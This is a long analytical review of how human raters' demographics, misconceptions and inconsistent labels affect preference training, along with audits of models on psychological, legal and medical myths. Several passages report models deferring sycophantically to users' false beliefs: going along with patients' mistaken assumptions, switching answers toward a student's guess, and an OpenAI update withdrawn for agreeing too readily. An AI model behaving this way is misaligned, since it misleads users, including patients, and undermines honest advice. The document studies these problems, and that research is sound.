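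According to the paper, men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did. This figure compares odds, and the difference in probability is smaller. If a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, a similar man would have about a 45% chance. If a white liberal had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware, a white conservative would have about a 56% chance and a Black liberal about 59%. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

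The researchers then tuned separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They used DPO, which needs no reward model, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model.

Copies tuned on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than copies tuned on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each answer was also marked as emotionally aware or not. Copies tuned on liberals' ratings wrote about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred than copies tuned on conservatives' (a gap of 0.049), and the gap between copies tuned on white and Black participants' ratings was similar, with more from the white participants' copies (0.046). All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models.

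Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the copies tuned on women's and men's ratings. Tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, less than twice the gap between the liberals' and conservatives' copies. The choice of raters therefore mattered considerably for emotional awareness but little for toxicity. These differences also took very little data to produce. Only 138 participants were Black, so each copy in the comparison by ethnicity learned from at most 690 ratings.

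Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the copies of the model tuned on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Generous rating alone can't explain this, because DPO learns from which answer was rated higher, and adding a point to every rating doesn't change the order. The groups may have ranked the answers differently. The result also depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgment of what counted as emotionally aware. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but that doesn't show whose idea of emotional awareness the scores reflect. Black participants might have preferred the answers from the copy tuned on their own ratings.

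### What the developer does with the ratings

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and combined the ratings. Most of these choices changed toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or agree/disagree | 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, a method that scores the model's own new answers | 0.139 |

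People who read the same answer gave it different ratings about 85% of the time, so the method of handling disagreement affected most of the data. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. Taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158, hardly better than using only one rating per answer (0.146). Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039.

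Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Keeping every rating may also have helped simply by giving the model more examples. Having fewer examples probably accounts for much of the poor result with unanimous answers, since so few were unanimous. It doesn't explain why averaging beat the majority vote, because both leave one label per answer. An average can reflect that one person in three found a remark offensive, which a majority vote discards.

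Keeping every rater's label could help or hurt when the raters hold misconceptions. If one rater in three knows that common-law marriage doesn't exist in England, a majority vote discards the only correct labels, while keeping every label preserves them. If two in three know it, the majority vote gives the right answer and the other methods let some of the error back in. The goal in this experiment was lower toxicity, so the raters who objected always pushed toward it, but raters who dissent on a factual question may be wrong.

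### Whose opinions reward models match

Ali and colleagues knew who had supplied each rating. With most reward models, researchers can only test whose opinions the finished model resembles. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups.

A reward model doesn't fill in surveys, but it can score each possible reply to a question. Yang turned those scores into percentages, with higher-scoring replies getting larger shares, and compared them with the percentages of each group who had chosen each reply. For replies that run in order, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the measure is

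alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible replies, and W is the least movement needed to turn one set of percentages into the other, measured as the share moved times the number of steps it moves. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match. If a question has four replies and the reward model matches a group's answers except that 20% of its total sits one step too far along, W is 0.2 and the alignment is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93.

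How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, with a similar measure, the score for all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the groups matched best were largely the same across the seven models. When groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67 overall. It was highest for income groups, at 0.91, and much lower for ethnic groups (0.3) and US citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people in the American South and people with less formal education. People with strong political ideologies and members of some religious groups were among the worst matched.

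If reward models simply copied their raters, one would expect a different result, because the raters in the early projects were mostly graduates and many lived outside the United States. The explanation may be partly arithmetical. A reward model that gives all the replies similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which will resemble those of any group whose answers are widely spread, whatever its members think. People with strong ideologies tend to give answers at one end of the scale, so the model would match them badly.

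Reward models also inherit some leanings from the language models they are built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had reward models score answers that eight language models wrote to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model, or a closely related model, higher than other reward models did. This held whichever preference data the developers used, although the data also had an effect. A reward model's resemblance to a group of people is therefore weak evidence that such people trained it.

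### When groups mostly agree

Dividing raters by demographic group may make little difference for many questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is terrified of layoffs should admit it to an equally frightened team. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas, and the researchers counted how often raters chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled option.

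The rates were similar across groups. English and American participants both chose the empathetic option 42% of the time. The largest gap by age or nationality was six percentage points, between 18- to 34-year-olds (47%) and 45- to 54-year-olds (41%) on empathy. These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so two groups with the same rate could still have chosen empathy in different situations. The breakdown also omits politics and ethnicity, the traits that affected emotional awareness in Ali and colleagues' study. That study found no significant effect of gender on emotional awareness, sensitivity or helpfulness, so the two sets of results hardly conflict.

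Finished models evidently don't always reflect widely shared lay opinions. Even where at least eight in ten participants chose the same action, some of the leading models recommended the opposite in 15 to 20% of cases. For example, nine in ten thought the frightened manager should keep a brave face, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting the fear. However, the 550 participants hadn't trained these models, and the models' actual raters might have liked that advice.

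### Why demographic group is a poor stand-in for knowledge

Medical knowledge varies widely within groups such as women, conservatives and Germans. Suppose 55% of women and 50% of men prefer the correct answer about antibiotics, compared with 98% of doctors. The formula that links votes to rewards would give the correct answer a lead of 0.2 in a reward model trained on women, 0 in one trained on men and 3.9 in one trained on doctors. An experiment that compared women with men would find almost no effect, even if raters' knowledge made a large difference.

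Members of a group often disagree on matters of opinion too. Agreement on toxicity ratings within Ali and colleagues' groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nationality and education are also unreliable guides to what raters believe. Many people in England believe the myth of common-law marriage, and Morgan and colleagues found Australian graduates no less likely than others to see people with mental illness as dangerous.

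Ali and colleagues gave their tuned models 1,000 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge to show how capable the models were. The scores of copies tuned on opposing groups never differed by more than three percentage points, and no group's copies did better in all seven models. This is consistent with models getting their knowledge from the first stage of training, but the participants had rated rude and tactful remarks about gender, which were unlikely to teach a model any science anyway.

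Data for a better experiment already exist. In MultiPref, a public collection covering 5,323 prompts, two crowdworkers and two domain experts independently compared each pair of answers. A researcher could train one reward model on the crowdworkers' labels and another on the experts', with the same prompts, answers and starting model. The studies found in the search used MultiPref for other purposes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) pooled both groups' votes to measure how divided people were. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the annotators' agreement and their own reports as signs of how strongly people preferred an answer.

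In such a comparison, the experts' reward model might do better merely because their labels were more consistent, so the researcher would have to add random errors to those labels until the two sets were equally noisy. A general collection probably also contains few questions about colds and even fewer about cohabitation in England, so the comparison could show whether expertise makes a difference overall but not whether it removes popular myths.

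### Whether labels express beliefs at all

A label may not reflect what the rater thinks, though the argument so far has assumed that it does. A rater in Manila who has never considered English cohabitation law still has to choose one of the two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for a response with no opinion behind it. They distinguish this from a preference the rater constructs on the spot, which reflects real considerations but may change with the wording or the rater's mood.

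In two public datasets, people sometimes gave very different ratings to the same content or to a reworded version of it. In the first, some people rated an identical exchange more than once, and one of them gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the second, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Some pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version.

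These inconsistencies don't cancel out as random ones mostly would, because the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing them therefore reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements make the results more permissive. Part of the difference could be an effect of the scale, since someone who gives almost every request 95 out of 100 will look very consistent. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting a different group.

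These were ratings on a 100-point scale, and many concerned values. Judgments are probably more reliable when raters choose between two answers and one is plainly better, as Ghafouri and colleagues say. A narrower question may also help, because "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and comforting to another. Coyne points to a 2022 project at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that asked annotators whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Asking whether an answer misstates the law on cohabitation would similarly make ratings depend less on taste, though a rater who believed the myth would still get it wrong.

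In a different experiment, reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters know what they have chosen. Fifty people compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's early dataset. After some of the choices, they saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as the person's choice. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

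Some participants praised the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, called it specific and accurate. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, as though they remembered it but hadn't noticed the swap. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected to the swap described it, so some participants may have stayed silent out of politeness or because they wanted to finish the job.

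The experiment undermines the practice of asking raters to explain their choices to find out what they believe. A written reason for preferring the answer about common-law marriage might have come from rereading that answer. The experiment doesn't show that the original labels were wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and a person can pick the better answer for a good reason and forget the reason a minute later.

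Random labels also affect what a reward model learns. Wu trained reward models on the same dataset after reversing some of the labels at random. In the smaller of two models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Raters who choose at random because they know nothing about cohabitation law could therefore make a reward model rely more on length, even if they have no misconceptions. Labels may also vary with the rater's working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that prolonged stress could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, though this is still a hypothesis.

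People may be more likely to notice a swap when it involves their actual beliefs than when it involves a choice between unfamiliar texts. In earlier research that Wu cites, experimenters reversed people's stated moral attitudes, and people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, compared with 9% here. Someone who has assumed for years that she is her boyfriend's common-law wife would probably object if she were told she had just chosen the answer saying she wasn't.

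## Whether trained models hold popular misconceptions

Researchers can test a trained model for popular misconceptions without knowing who rated its answers, and several teams have done so in psychology, law and medicine. These audits show how often a model goes wrong but reveal less about why, since an error may come from the training text, the raters or the user's own message. They also become outdated quickly. The newest model in the audits below is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and some of the other models date from 2024 or earlier.

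### Two studies of psychological myths

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements from a book on popular psychology myths. The statements included the claims that most mentally ill people are violent and that people with schizophrenia have multiple personalities. The models had to answer "True" or "False" and then explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. Psychology students in an earlier study accepted 63% in one set of results and 51% in another.

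Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, reported the opposite for autism. In May 2025 they put 28 statements to 178 people living in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and the models made more errors than the people.

| | Koopman and Zuccon | Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 50 myths | 18 myths and 10 facts, two of them repeats |
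| Models' answers | True or false | Percentage of agreement |
| People's answers | Believed or not | Five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counting as agreement |
| People | Psychology students | Residents of Spain, 89% with a degree |
| People's reported error rate | 63% and 51% | 36.2% |
| Models' reported error rate | 8% to 24% | 41.6% to 48.7% |

The scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a person and a model both doubt the statement that autistic people cannot control their emotions, but see a little truth in it. The person chooses 2 out of 5, which counts as rejecting the myth completely. The model's answer is recorded as 25% agreement, which counts as a quarter of an error. Even a person who chose the neutral midpoint would count as rejecting the myth. The rule works against people on the true statements, where a neutral answer counts as a mistake, but there were fewer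 true statements than myths.

Several of the autism myths exaggerate real difficulties, such as "They do not adapt to changes", so it is easy to partly agree with them. Koopman and Zuccon's format doesn't detect partial agreement, because a model that gives a myth a 30% chance of being true would normally answer "False". Their list also contains no true statements, so a model that answered "False" to everything would get a perfect score. A few of the myths are debatable too, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people, which many psychiatrists would at least partly defend.

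The two groups of people also differed. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel recruited through social media, universities and community contacts, and about one participant in five was close to an autistic person. Their participants therefore probably knew more about autism than most people do. Education may matter less, since earlier research that Koopman and Zuccon cite found that it had little influence on belief in the 50 myths.

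The autism paper's reported human error rate of 36.2% also doesn't match its item-by-item results. On average, people agreed with the 18 myths 22% of the time and with the facts 72% of the time, which gives an error rate of about 24%. Averaging people's agreement with every distinct statement, true or false, gives 37%, which is closer to the reported figure. If the reported "error rates" are agreement rates, someone who answered everything correctly would score 31%, and the models' higher scores might partly reflect agreement with more of the facts. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the models' results for each item and also reports that people did better than the models on 18 of the statements.

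The autism study is therefore weak evidence that models believe more myths than people do. Koopman and Zuccon's result is more convincing, at least for well-known myths, though a test that mixed true and false statements would be better. In the autism study, the models reportedly did well on claims that scientists have often debunked, such as that screens cause autism, and worse on claims about autistic people's emotional and social lives. The same division appears in research on schizophrenia, where models seem to have more trouble with attitudes than with plain facts.

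### Stigma towards people with schizophrenia or addiction

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, gave five models the descriptions from the American surveys that Pescosolido and colleagues analysed. Each described a person with symptoms of schizophrenia, depression or alcohol dependence, or with ordinary daily troubles. The models answered questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. None of the models showed stigma towards the person with ordinary troubles.

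Most of the models' answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. All five models always answered that they would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family, and the largest Llama model almost always rated the person with schizophrenia as likely to be violent towards others. The researchers had given the models instructions based on clinical guidelines, including one not to stigmatise, so these results probably understate the problem.

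These percentages are hard to compare with surveys of people. Moore and colleagues used a setting that makes a model choose its most probable answer each time, whereas people's answers vary. In Morgan and colleagues' Australian survey, 64.4% of those who read about long-term schizophrenia were unwilling to have the person marry into the family. With this setting, a model that had learned Australian opinion perfectly would answer "unwilling" 100% of the time and so look more prejudiced than the public. The question also doesn't literally apply to a chatbot, which has no family, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere.

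In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) extended the test to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They had each model write out its reasoning before answering, and looked for stigma in both the reasoning and the answer. One model accepted a woman with depression into the family because her illness was treatable, which suggests it might have rejected her if the illness were untreatable. Another concluded that working with a man who had symptoms of schizophrenia would be unsafe, although the description included no threats or violence.

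In every model, stigma was more common in the reasoning than in the final answers. Assumptions about danger appeared mostly in the cases of schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, as they do among the public. The more capable Claude models gave less stigmatising answers, but their reasoning did not show the same improvement. This matters in practice because a landlord who asks an open question about a tenant receives something more like the reasoning than like a choice from A to E.

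Some of what Sankar and colleagues counted as stigma is open to dispute. They counted it against a model if it rated self-harm as "somewhat likely", but a careful clinician might well worry about a man who hears voices telling him what to do. Answers about the person with ordinary troubles also received many stigma tags, mostly because models treated normal worries as symptoms, which is a fault in a therapist but not a popular prejudice. Claude Opus 4.5 did the tagging and was also one of the models tested. It received far fewer tags than the others for the ordinary troubles (18, against 40 to 58). The researchers checked its tags against clinicians' judgements on 100 examples and found close agreement. They work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company, which also paid for the study.

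Sankar and colleagues found that two common stereotypes were missing from the models' reasoning. No model treated recovery as impossible or mental illness as a moral failing, although the researchers asked directly in one question whether bad character might be the cause. If models simply absorbed public prejudice, those ideas should have appeared too. The patterns were similar across models from different companies, which the researchers attribute to shared training data and objectives. But companies that recruit raters from the same public would also produce similar models, so we can't tell from the similarity whether the patterns come from the training text or the raters.

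Models' stigmatizing language about addiction comes partly from users. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review, cites research in which models often used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", particularly when the user had done so. It also cites research in which models sometimes introduced such terms unprompted, so the user's wording can't explain every case. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models the same stigma scales in English and Chinese, which tests whether a model expresses the same attitude in both languages.

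A model can also predict prejudice without sharing it. In an older study, *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts*, all four models predicted that a person with schizophrenia would face discrimination. Given the surveys, that is probably accurate.

### Lay judgement in law

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three published experiments on lay judgement, using models in place of people. The eight models included GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In some runs the model played a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education, and in others it had no role. Each run started afresh, so a model couldn't adjust its answers to match earlier ones.

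The negligence experiment described people who had caused accidents after failing to take a precaution. It varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. Law textbooks emphasise the cost, but the original participants cared more about what other people did. On a 21-point scale, they judged the failure 5.0 points more negligent when the precaution was common, but only 1.1 points more negligent when it was cheap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models playing a role showed the same pattern with larger effects, 9.7 points for the common precaution and 4.4 for the cheap one. Without a role, the effects were 8.5 and 6.8. Arbel suggests that models may have learned from legal texts to give more weight to cost, or that the original study was too small to detect a real effect of cost in people.

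In the consent experiment, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the clerk lies about either the product or the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also rated the customer's consent higher in that case (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for the lie about the product). Legal doctrine would suggest lower consent when the lie was about the points. The models' ratings were also higher for the lie about the points, but they were much lower than people's overall (2.4 for the points and 2.1 for the product). Arbel speculates that later training made models stricter about consent, though the experiment couldn't test this.

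The last experiment involved a $2.99 fee hidden in a contract's small print after the seller had promised that there would be no fees. All eight models rated the likelihood that a court would enforce the fee highest, whether the customer had truly consented to it second, and its fairness lowest. Lay people and people with legal training had both given the same order, so it can't show whose views the models share. In the size of their ratings, five of the eight models were closer to the lay participants than to those from Harvard and Yale law schools, which is no better than one would expect by chance. Telling the models to play ordinary people moved their ratings slightly towards the lay ones.

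Whether a match with lay opinion is an error depends on the legal question. If a court asks whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, what ordinary people understand by it is close to being the answer, and a model that reproduces their understanding is right. But lay people tend to think small print is more binding than it is, so a model that agreed with them about whether a court would enforce the hidden fee would have picked up a popular misconception. The models' ratings of enforceability were close to the lay ratings, but the models had been told to play ordinary people. The ratings may therefore show only that the models can imitate lay people, not what they would tell a customer who asked for advice.

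Negligence falls in between, because courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. None of these experiments covered common-law marriage in England, where a model that matched lay opinion would be wrong.

### Health misconceptions and the user's part in them

Medical misconceptions are very common. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions*, a paper on gum disease, cites an American study in which more than 94% of participants held at least one. Models seem to do much better on famous myths. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 eleven vaccine myths. The models consistently rejected them, even when the user posed as a convinced believer, though their answers to believers were harder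 to read.

Vaccine myths are an easy test because models can learn from the rebuttals that health agencies have published for years. The user also stated the myth openly. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) makes the related criticism that most medical tests use clean questions, while real questions often come with misleading information.

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 real questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. In each, the patient had assumed something false and the clinician corrected it instead of answering directly. In one example, modelled on real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to remove a splinter. A red, injured toe is dangerous for someone with diabetes, so she needs to have it examined in person. GPT-5 warned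 her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, and then explained how to do it.

The researchers tested five models on 100 of the questions. They counted how often an answer corrected at least one false assumption, and how often it still went along with the false assumption, usually by giving the patient what she asked for. In another test, they gave the models a list of the patient's false assumptions along with the question.

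| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Went along with it anyway | Went along with it when given the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

At least 61% of GPT-5's answers must have done both, since 88% and 73% add up to 161%. Ignorance can't be the main explanation, because the models often went along with an assumption even after the researchers had told them it was false. Sambara and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to equate being helpful with answering the question asked, and that the reward often depends on the person who asked it. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

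Under the test's strict criterion, any instructions for removing the splinter counted as going along with the patient, even if the answer also included advice to go to hospital. The test didn't measure how often models correct patients who are right. GPT-5 helped to select the questions and graded the answers, although its grades agreed with doctors' 93% of the time on a sample, and using Claude as the grader made little difference. Most importantly for the question of raters, many of the false assumptions were personal misreadings rather than popular beliefs. One patient trusted a smart ring that showed a pulse of 20 beats a minute, and another assumed that a small lump was lymphoma. The results are therefore very weak evidence about whether lay raters' beliefs have reached the models, though they are highly informative about how models respond to mistaken users.

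Users can also influence how models answer exam questions. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, asked five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's guess. A wrong guess cut the accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, by up to 15 percentage points, and a correct guess raised it by about as much. Across all prompts that included a guess, GPT-4.1 nano switched to an answer the student had mentioned 18.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for the older GPT-4o. Suggestions mostly had little effect on GPT-4.1 nano when it had already assigned them a very low probability, which is consistent with the earlier point that pressure has the most effect where a model is uncertain.

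Koopman and Zuccon also found that whether models accepted psychological myths depended on what came with the question. The models generally accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe". In another test, the researchers supplied a passage, written by a language model, arguing for each myth. Llama 3.3 then accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. When the passages argued against the myths, every model except GPT-4o rejected all the myths.

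Sometimes a user's false belief is a psychiatric symptom. Moore and colleagues gave language models a message in which the user claimed to be dead, a recognised delusion, and was puzzled that other people were behaving as usual. None of the models said that the user was alive. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model responded appropriately to only about 45% of the messages that expressed delusions.

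Raters can cause this kind of deference even if they share none of the users' beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, saying it had weakened the main reward, which had kept this tendency in check.

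Users may struggle to correct this. Bo and colleagues asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to fix faulty models with the help of two chatbots. The researchers had instructed one chatbot to go along with the students' misconceptions, while the other corrected them without explicitly being told to. Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference, and on average they rated both as equally helpful. Ratings like these would give a developer no reason to prefer the chatbot that corrected misconceptions.

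### Comparing models before and after preference training

Researchers could separate the three routes by asking the same questions at different stages. The base policy's error rate on neutral questions shows what came from text, including any example answers it learned to copy. The change after preference training, still on neutral questions, shows the effect of that training. The further change when the user hints at a false belief shows the user's effect. Suppose a base policy repeats the common-law marriage myth in 10% of its answers, the trained model repeats it in 15%, and the trained model repeats it in 30% when the user already thinks she is married. The text would then account for 10 points, preference training for 5 and the user's hint for 15. (The last 15 could include deference that raters had taught the model, so the base policy should face the same hint.)

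Most of the audits above tested only finished models. The early evidence on the middle step comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects including health and law. When it appeared in 2021, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

Training with lay raters appeared to improve results on TruthfulQA, a test made of popular myths. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Bai and colleagues also reported improvement after preference training at Anthropic. If lay raters had mainly been passing on popular myths, scores on this test should have fallen.

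But the comparison with GPT-3 combines the effect of the raters' rankings with that of the example answers InstructGPT first learned to copy. Caution may also have helped InstructGPT's score, since a model that declines to give a definite answer avoids stating a falsehood. And InstructGPT could have repeated a few myths more often without this showing in an average over 817 questions.

The more recent *More RLHF, More Trust?* compared open models and found the opposite. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, mostly because of training the models to copy example answers. The studies used different models, training data and scoring, so their conflicting results don't show that preference training has become more harmful. Neither study compared lay raters with specialists. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on its questions and answers, which makes a high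 score today less informative.

### An experiment to isolate the raters' part

The missing comparison would start from one model and change only who supplies the labels. Researchers would take an open model that has not yet had preference training and measure how often it repeats each of several hundred misconceptions. They would then write questions on some of these topics, such as colds and diet, and generate two answers to each. In some pairs, one answer would contain a misconception, and the false answer would be the better written one half the time. Lay and specialist raters would judge the same pairs.

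The researchers would next train one copy of the model on the lay labels and another on the same number of specialist labels, with the same settings. They would train a third copy on randomly assigned labels to see how training changes the model when the labels carry no information. As with the MultiPref labels, they would also have to make the lay and specialist labels equally noisy.

The final test would cover topics that the raters never saw, such as cohabitation and schizophrenia, as well as new questions about colds. Each question would have three versions, one neutral, one in which the user assumes the misconception and one in which she doubts it. To measure attitudes, the test could include requests for advice about a tenant or a job applicant that differ only in the person's diagnosis. Specialists would grade the answers without knowing which copy of the model wrote them.

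| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Misconceptions increase with lay labels but not with specialist labels | Lay raters passed them on |
| They stay level with lay labels and fall with specialist labels | They came from the text, and lay raters failed to correct them |
| They increase by the same amount in all three copies | The training procedure caused the increase |
| The lay and specialist copies differ only when the user hints at a belief | Lay raters taught the model to defer to users |

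Suppose the specialist copy repeats misconceptions in 10% of its answers and the lay copy in 15%. The researchers would need about 690 independent answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the lay copy's rate were 12% instead, they would need about 3,800 from each.

A model that answers a question about common-law marriage incorrectly once will probably do so again, so researchers would learn little about misconceptions in general from 690 answers to the same question. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, ten of them would carry about as much information as two independent answers, and each copy would have to answer about 380 different questions ten times each. Giving both copies the same questions would reduce that number somewhat. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times,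 because two copies trained on identical labels can still differ by chance.

This design would not show how the training text itself produces misconceptions. To study that, Koopman and Zuccon suggest further training OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data, on text that supports or refutes particular myths. Training each version on lay and specialist labels would then show whether raters do more harm when the model's earlier training text mostly supported the myth.

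## How far specialists agree, and whether they prefer safer answers

Replacing lay raters with specialists helps only if the specialists broadly agree about which answers are good, and if they prefer accurate and safe answers to ones that are merely longer or better laid out. If they disagree, a model learns mostly the preferences of the particular specialists who rated its answers. Recent research casts doubt on both conditions, though some of the doubt comes from how researchers measured agreement.

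### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and compulsions, and had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 answer each one. Three psychiatrists practised scoring together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each of the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between the raters and from random error. The ICC was 0.087 for whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI, and 0.295 for active listening, the highest of the eight qualities. Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor. The ICC for correctness, the quality closest to misconceptions, was 0.204. Averaging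 the three psychiatrists' marks raised the ICCs, but none exceeded 0.556.

The psychiatrists differed most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where their marks deviated by an average of 0.60 points. The average was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, where they differed least. It is worrying that they agreed least on the dangerous topics, but the gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

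Interviews afterwards explained some of the disagreement. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 for clarity about limits, and reserved high marks for answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. The third cared most about whether an answer would lead someone to seek help, since a safe but cold answer may make a person close the chat and not try again.

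Jafari and colleagues call this disagreement principled because each psychiatrist applied a consistent standard that is defensible within the profession. More discussion would produce agreement only if at least one of them gave up a reasonable view of good care. Averaging their marks gives a standard that none of the three holds.

This is convincing for clarity about limits, but it doesn't show that psychiatrists would be useless for preference training. The version of the ICC that the researchers used counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, though strictness alone doesn't change which of two answers a rater prefers. (A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 will still have little to say about which of two answers is better on that quality.)

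The marks for potential harm are harder to interpret, because the paper first says that 5 is the best mark on every quality and later says that higher marks mean more harm. If higher marks did mean more harm, the strict psychiatrist, whose averages for harm were above 4.7, thought almost every answer was close to the most harmful possible. It seems likelier that 5 meant harmless. The gaps between raters on these qualities were at most about 0.7 points, so all three probably considered most of the answers fairly safe. The low ICCs for harm, 0.161 and 0.186, would then partly reflect how few harmful answers there were to agree about.

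The psychiatrists had all trained in the United States, and none rated the same answer twice. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement can happen, and ask for other panels to repeat the study before anyone generalises from it.

### Physicians who split over the same criterion

Much more data exists for general medicine. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, includes physicians' verdicts on whether an answer meets a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

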